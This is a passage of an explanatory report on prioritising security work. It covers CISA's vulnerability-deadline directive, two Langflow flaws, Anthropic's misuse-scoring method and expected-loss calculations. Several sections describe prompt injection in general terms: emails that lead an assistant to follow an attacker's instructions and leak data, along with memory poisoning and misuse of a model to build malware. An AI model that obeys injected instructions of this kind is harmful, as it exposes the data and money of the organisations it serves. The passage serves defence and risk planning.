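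Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the full set of deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for its matching rules. Private companies do not have to follow the directive, but CISA (2026) recommends its approach to any organisation.

### The method behind the deadlines

The directive uses a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Many security teams rank flaws by their Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. SSVC replaces the score with a decision tree, in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. It is "stakeholder-specific" because a company that writes a patch and a hospital that installs it make different decisions and need different trees.

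According to Security Magazine, an earlier CISA decision tree had five questions, about exploitation, technical impact, automatability, the affected system's importance to the organisation's mission, and the effect on public well-being. The four results were Track, Track*, Attend and Act. The new directive drops the questions about mission and well-being and sets deadlines in days.

A decision tree makes it easy to see why a flaw received its deadline and which answer to dispute, but yes-or-no answers discard information. Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, lists three SSVC values for exploitation: none, a public proof of concept, and active. The directive only considers whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, so publishing a working exploit does not change the deadline by itself, and neither does the number of attacks once CISA has listed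 the flaw.

### A Langflow flaw, step by step

CVE-2026-55255 is a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, that lets someone with an account run another user's workflow. We can trace its deadline in public records.

1. MITRE's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) appeared on 23 June with a CVSS score of 9.9. CISA's assessment in the record noted a public proof of concept and total technical impact, but said an attacker could not reliably automate the attack.
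2. The flaw was not yet in the KEV catalogue. Under the table, an agency would have had 14 days to fix a server that outsiders could reach, and could have left an internal server until its next upgrade.
3. CISA added the flaw to the catalogue on 7 July. The deadline for an exposed server became three days, with a check for intruders. An internal server now had 14 days.

NIST's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026), the entry in the US national vulnerability database, gives a due date of 10 July. That date applies to exposed servers. Under the table's deadlines, an internal server would have until 21 July. An agency that took its full 14 days from 23 June would have finished on 7 July, the day CISA listed the flaw.

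MITRE's record gives version 1.9.2 as the first safe one, while NIST's current description gives 1.9.1, so a careful administrator would install 1.9.2. In Glexia's copy of the updated record, CISA's assessment has changed from "poc" to "active" but still carries the date 23 June. Using that date to measure the delay before exploitation would give a misleading result of zero days.

Another Langflow flaw shows why severity is a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. MITRE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) gives it a score of 9.3, lower than 9.9, though on a different version of the CVSS scale. But attackers need no account to exploit it, and CISA considers it automatable, so an exposed server would get a three-day deadline even before any known attack. In the subtitle of *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255*, Clark (2026) writes more generally that flaws with higher scores "aren't always the most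 exploited".

Attacks on CVE-2026-33017 began about 20 hours after disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours* reports that no proof of concept was public, so the attackers had worked from the advisory. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue on 25 March 2026, and GCVE's copy of the entry shows a deadline of 8 April under the old directive. A deadline three days after MITRE published the record would have fallen on 23 March, 16 days earlier but still too late for the first victims. An agency could also have met that earlier deadline without looking for intruders, because the new table requires a check only for flaws in the KEV catalogue, and this one had not yet been added.

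According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the deadlines for security updates change when the facts change. Taking a server off the internet extends the deadline for CVE-2026-55255 from three days to 14, but it makes no difference for CVE-2026-33017, because an intruder already inside the network could automate the attack.

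### Attacks without a number

The directive works for Langflow because the flaws have CVE numbers and the developer can fix them. Prompt injection usually has no CVE number and no complete fix, because it results from how assistants are designed rather than from a mistake in one product. Some cases, such as EchoLeak, get a CVE number, but fixing one route into an assistant leaves the underlying weakness in place.

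A flaw without a CVE cannot be listed in the KEV catalogue, and CISA does not publish assessments of its automatability or impact. A patching deadline also means little when no patch exists, and customers of a hosted assistant could not install one anyway, because only the provider can change the model. When a listed flaw cannot be mitigated, CISA usually tells users to stop using the product, but few companies would do that with an assistant their whole staff relies on.

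Exposure is also hard to judge for AI assistants. Tenable takes "publicly exposed" to mean that outsiders can reach a system through an internet address. By that reading, an assistant on an internal network is not exposed, even if it reads every email that strangers send to the company. CERT/CC's broader wording, access by "untrusted entities via public networks", might include it. Tod Beardsley of runZero, who previously headed CISA's vulnerability-response section, expects disagreements about exposure even for ordinary systems. He asks, for example, whether a server becomes exposed when someone discovers a flaw in the firewall in front of it.

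An organisation can still borrow the questions. For example, an assistant that reads incoming email and can open a few shared folders counts as exposed because strangers can reach it. An attacker can automate the emails, although it is uncertain how reliably the attack works. The impact is partial. CERT/CC's definition of "partial" includes attacks with a low random chance of total control, which fits a model that follows an attacker's instructions only occasionally. With no known exploitation, the table gives 14 days. The organisation could use that as a deadline for restricting what the assistant can open or send, instead of waiting for a patch.

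Other public tools do cover prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks in LLM applications, and prompt injection came first in both the 2023 and 2025 editions. Volunteers from the industry propose and rank the entries, so the order mainly reflects expert opinion rather than the number of incidents each risk causes. The list covers only weaknesses in applications, so it leaves out the fake AI installers that made up most of Sophos' confirmed cases. OWASP's separate list for AI agents, published in December 2025, refers to real incidents, but experts still decided the order.

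OWASP is also developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Its 2025 draft starts from a flaw's CVSS score, combines it with ratings for features such as an agent's independence, memory and access to tools, then adjusts the result for what is known about exploitation. Evidence of real attacks therefore has some influence, but most of the score depends on the rater's judgement. AIVSS is useful for comparing agents that one team has rated by the same standard, but a score from another company may reflect a stricter rater.

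MITRE's maturity filter for ATLAS is the only one of these tools that depends mainly on recorded evidence of use. An analyst can use it to shortlist techniques that attackers have used at least once, but not to rank them.

### Adding or multiplying

The score that Anthropic gave its 832 banned accounts handles missing evidence in a different way. It is called the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), runs from 0 to 100 and combines three components:

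- the threat posed by the actor
- the model's contribution to the harm the actor asked for
- the observed or potential impact.

The usual formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add their components instead. They give the example of someone with clear malicious intent who uses Claude to build working malware but has no known victim. If the lack of a known victim counts as zero impact, multiplication removes the case from the list when catching it would be most useful.

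Here are four invented cases, with each component rated from 0 to 10 and given equal weight. These are not Anthropic's scales or weights.

| Case | Actor | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal with working malware, no known victim | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Small fraud with a few victims | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 36 |
| Intrusion in progress | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 216 |
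| Plan to attack a power grid, refused by the model | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

Adding the scores ranks the malware developer well above the small fraud, but multiplying them ranks the developer last because one of the developer's scores is zero. That zero means only that nobody has found a victim, though victims may exist. If the analyst entered 1 instead, the product would jump from 0 to 72, twice the fraud's, while the sum would rise only from 17 to 18.

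Adding the ratings gives the failed power-grid plan the highest score even though the model gave no help, because high ratings for the actor and the impact make up for the zero. Multiplying them gives zero, which is a much better estimate of the harm the model has contributed to. An investigator might still want to know about the person behind the plan.

Addition therefore suits a team deciding which accounts to examine first, and multiplication suits estimates of expected damage. Guru and colleagues state that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. ARiES draws on records of real misuse, but Anthropic's staff chose the components, so it mixes data with expert judgement.

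They also tested one of those choices by removing technical sophistication from the score. The six highest-ranked actors stayed in the same order, and the rest of the ranking hardly changed. A company can run the same check on its own list of threats by dropping one factor at a time. If the top of the list changes completely, the order depends more on the choice of method than on the threats.

### The expected-loss test

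A company deciding whether to pay for a defence can use a simple test:

Act if probability × loss × share prevented > cost

The probability and the cost have to cover the same period, usually a year. The share prevented is the part of the expected loss that the defence would remove.

The probability has to be the company's own. The 15 per cent in the model judgement is the chance that thieves are exploiting hidden web instructions at scale somewhere, which is very different from the chance that they will rob a particular company. Suppose the company would face a 1 per cent yearly risk if exploitation at scale is happening and 0.05 per cent if it is not:

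0.15 × 1% + 0.85 × 0.05% ≈ 0.2%

Nearly four fifths of this risk comes from the possibility that the analyst called highly unlikely. A company that rounded "highly unlikely" down to zero would underestimate its risk by a factor of four.

Now compare this rare, severe attack with a common, mild one. All the figures below are invented.

| | Data theft through an AI agent | Fake AI software |
|---|---|---|
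| Yearly probability | 0.2% | 30% |
| Loss | $5 million | $20,000 |
| Defence | Separate the agent from customer records | Allow only approved software |
| Share prevented | 60% | 50% |
| Loss avoided per year | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Yearly cost | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Loss avoided per dollar | $1.50 | $3.00 |

Both defences pass the test. If money is short, the company should start with fake software, which gives twice the return per dollar.

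A tenfold change in the probability of data theft would change this order. At 2 per cent, separating the agent avoids $60,000 in losses a year, or $15 per dollar spent, and moves to the top. At 0.02 per cent, it avoids only $600 a year and is not worth its cost. The probability of fake software is easier to estimate, because a company that sees several attempts a year can use its own records.

A tenfold range is reasonable for a new type of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a study in which nine cybersecurity experts estimated, before and after a discussion, how much AI increases different parts of a risk. Their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage, than for other estimates. The experts also differed widely in how confident they were.

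The calculation is still useful because the analyst only has to judge whether the yearly probability is above or below two thresholds. Separating the agent is worth its cost above about 0.13 per cent, and it is a better choice than the software rule above 0.4 per cent.

A cheaper defence may be worth buying whichever probability is correct. Suppose the company can require a person to approve any transfer of customer records by the agent, which costs $300 a year and prevents 40 per cent of the loss. This avoids $4,000 a year at the original probability and $400 at a tenth of it, more than it costs in both cases. It also makes the more expensive defence less valuable. If separation still prevents 60 per cent of the remaining loss, it now avoids only $3,600 a year at the original probability, less than its $4,000 cost. A company that assessed each defence separately would have bought both, because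 separation alone would avoid $6,000 a year.

The test treats a 0.2 per cent chance of losing $5 million as equal to a certain loss of $10,000. A small company that would go bankrupt after losing $5 million should give such an attack more weight, or insure against it. The result also depends on whose losses are counted. If customers bear most of the harm from a theft of their data, a company that counts only its own costs will spend too little on preventing it.

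### Whether to wait for evidence

The thresholds don't cover cases where nobody knows the probability. Some security specialists would put resources mainly where attackers are already active. Others think that with attacks on AI, this would mean acting too late.

The first argument for prioritising by observed exploitation is that security teams have limited capacity. CISA's 2021 directive, *BOD 22-01*, noted that the national database already contained more than 160,000 flaws. Attackers have exploited only about 6 per cent of published CVEs, so a team that treats them all alike spends most of its time on flaws that nobody exploits. Verizon's figures suggest that organisations can't keep up even with the flaws known to be exploited, so each hour spent on a hypothetical attack on a model may delay a patch for a flaw that attackers are already using. Waiting until an attack is observed does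 little harm if a defence can be in place within a day.

The case against waiting for evidence of exploitation is strongest when attacks begin within hours. If attackers need 20 hours to exploit a flaw and CISA needs several days to list it, a team that waits for the listing will act after attacks have begun. Attacks that leave few traces might never produce the evidence.

Some decisions are also expensive to reverse. Suppose a company is building an agent and could keep its web browsing separate from customer records for $50,000 before launch. The same change would cost $400,000 after launch, when other systems depend on the agent. If the company would make the change later only if exploitation at scale became evident, waiting has a lower expected cost if the chance of that is below 12.5 per cent. That threshold falls inside the British range for "highly unlikely", so the company cannot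 decide from the label alone. The risk of thefts before the company notices the problem favours acting now, while the possibility that providers will solve the problem themselves favours waiting.

Much of this disagreement disappears when we consider one decision at a time. Observed exploitation is a good basis for ordering patches on internal systems, where a mistake usually means a few days' delay and the company can correct it. It is much less suitable for deciding what a new agent may read and do, because the design may last for years and attacks on it are hard to see. CISA's table already compromises by setting a three-day deadline for some exposed flaws that have no known exploitation. However, it doesn't cover attacks without a CVE, where companies most need to decide before the evidence is available.

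### Measures that suit both sides

Some defences are worth having whichever side is right, because they are cheap, easy to reverse or useful against ordinary problems too.

| Measure | AI-related attacks it limits | Ordinary problems it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require approval before an agent sends data to a new address or spends money | Theft and fraud through prompt injection | The agent's own mistakes | Delays, and people who approve without reading |
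| Give each agent access only to what its task needs | Prompt injection, memory poisoning | Damage from stolen passwords | Time to set up and maintain |
| Keep AI servers such as Langflow off the public internet | Automated attacks on exposed flaws | Attacks on flaws nobody has reported yet | Less convenient remote access |
| Put spending limits and alerts on cloud accounts | LLMjacking | Runaway programs | A legitimate job may stop |
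| Allow only approved software | Fake AI software, malicious packages | Other malware | Staff wait for approval |
| Keep a log of prompts and agents' actions | None directly, but attacks become visible | Disputes and errors | Storage, and risks to privacy |

Most of these measures can be in place within weeks, and a company can relax them if they cause too much trouble. Requiring approval works well for a few unusual transfers a month, but with hundreds a day, people soon click "yes" without looking. Restricting an agent's access avoids that problem, but it gets harder once the agent's usefulness depends on being able to reach everything.

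Logs deserve high priority even though they don't stop attacks. They raise the probability of detecting an attack, so a year without a recorded one is better evidence that none took place. They would also help an investigator tell a hidden instruction from a mistake by the model. But logs contain confidential material, so the company has to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

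A company can delay more expensive defences if it decides in advance what would trigger them. The company in the example could adopt the approval rule now and prepare a plan for separating the agent from customer records. If an AI provider confirmed thefts by two unrelated actors, and the company's yearly risk rose to 1 per cent, separation would avoid $18,000 a year in expected losses even with the approval rule in place. That would exceed the $4,000 cost of separation, so it would be time to carry out the plan.
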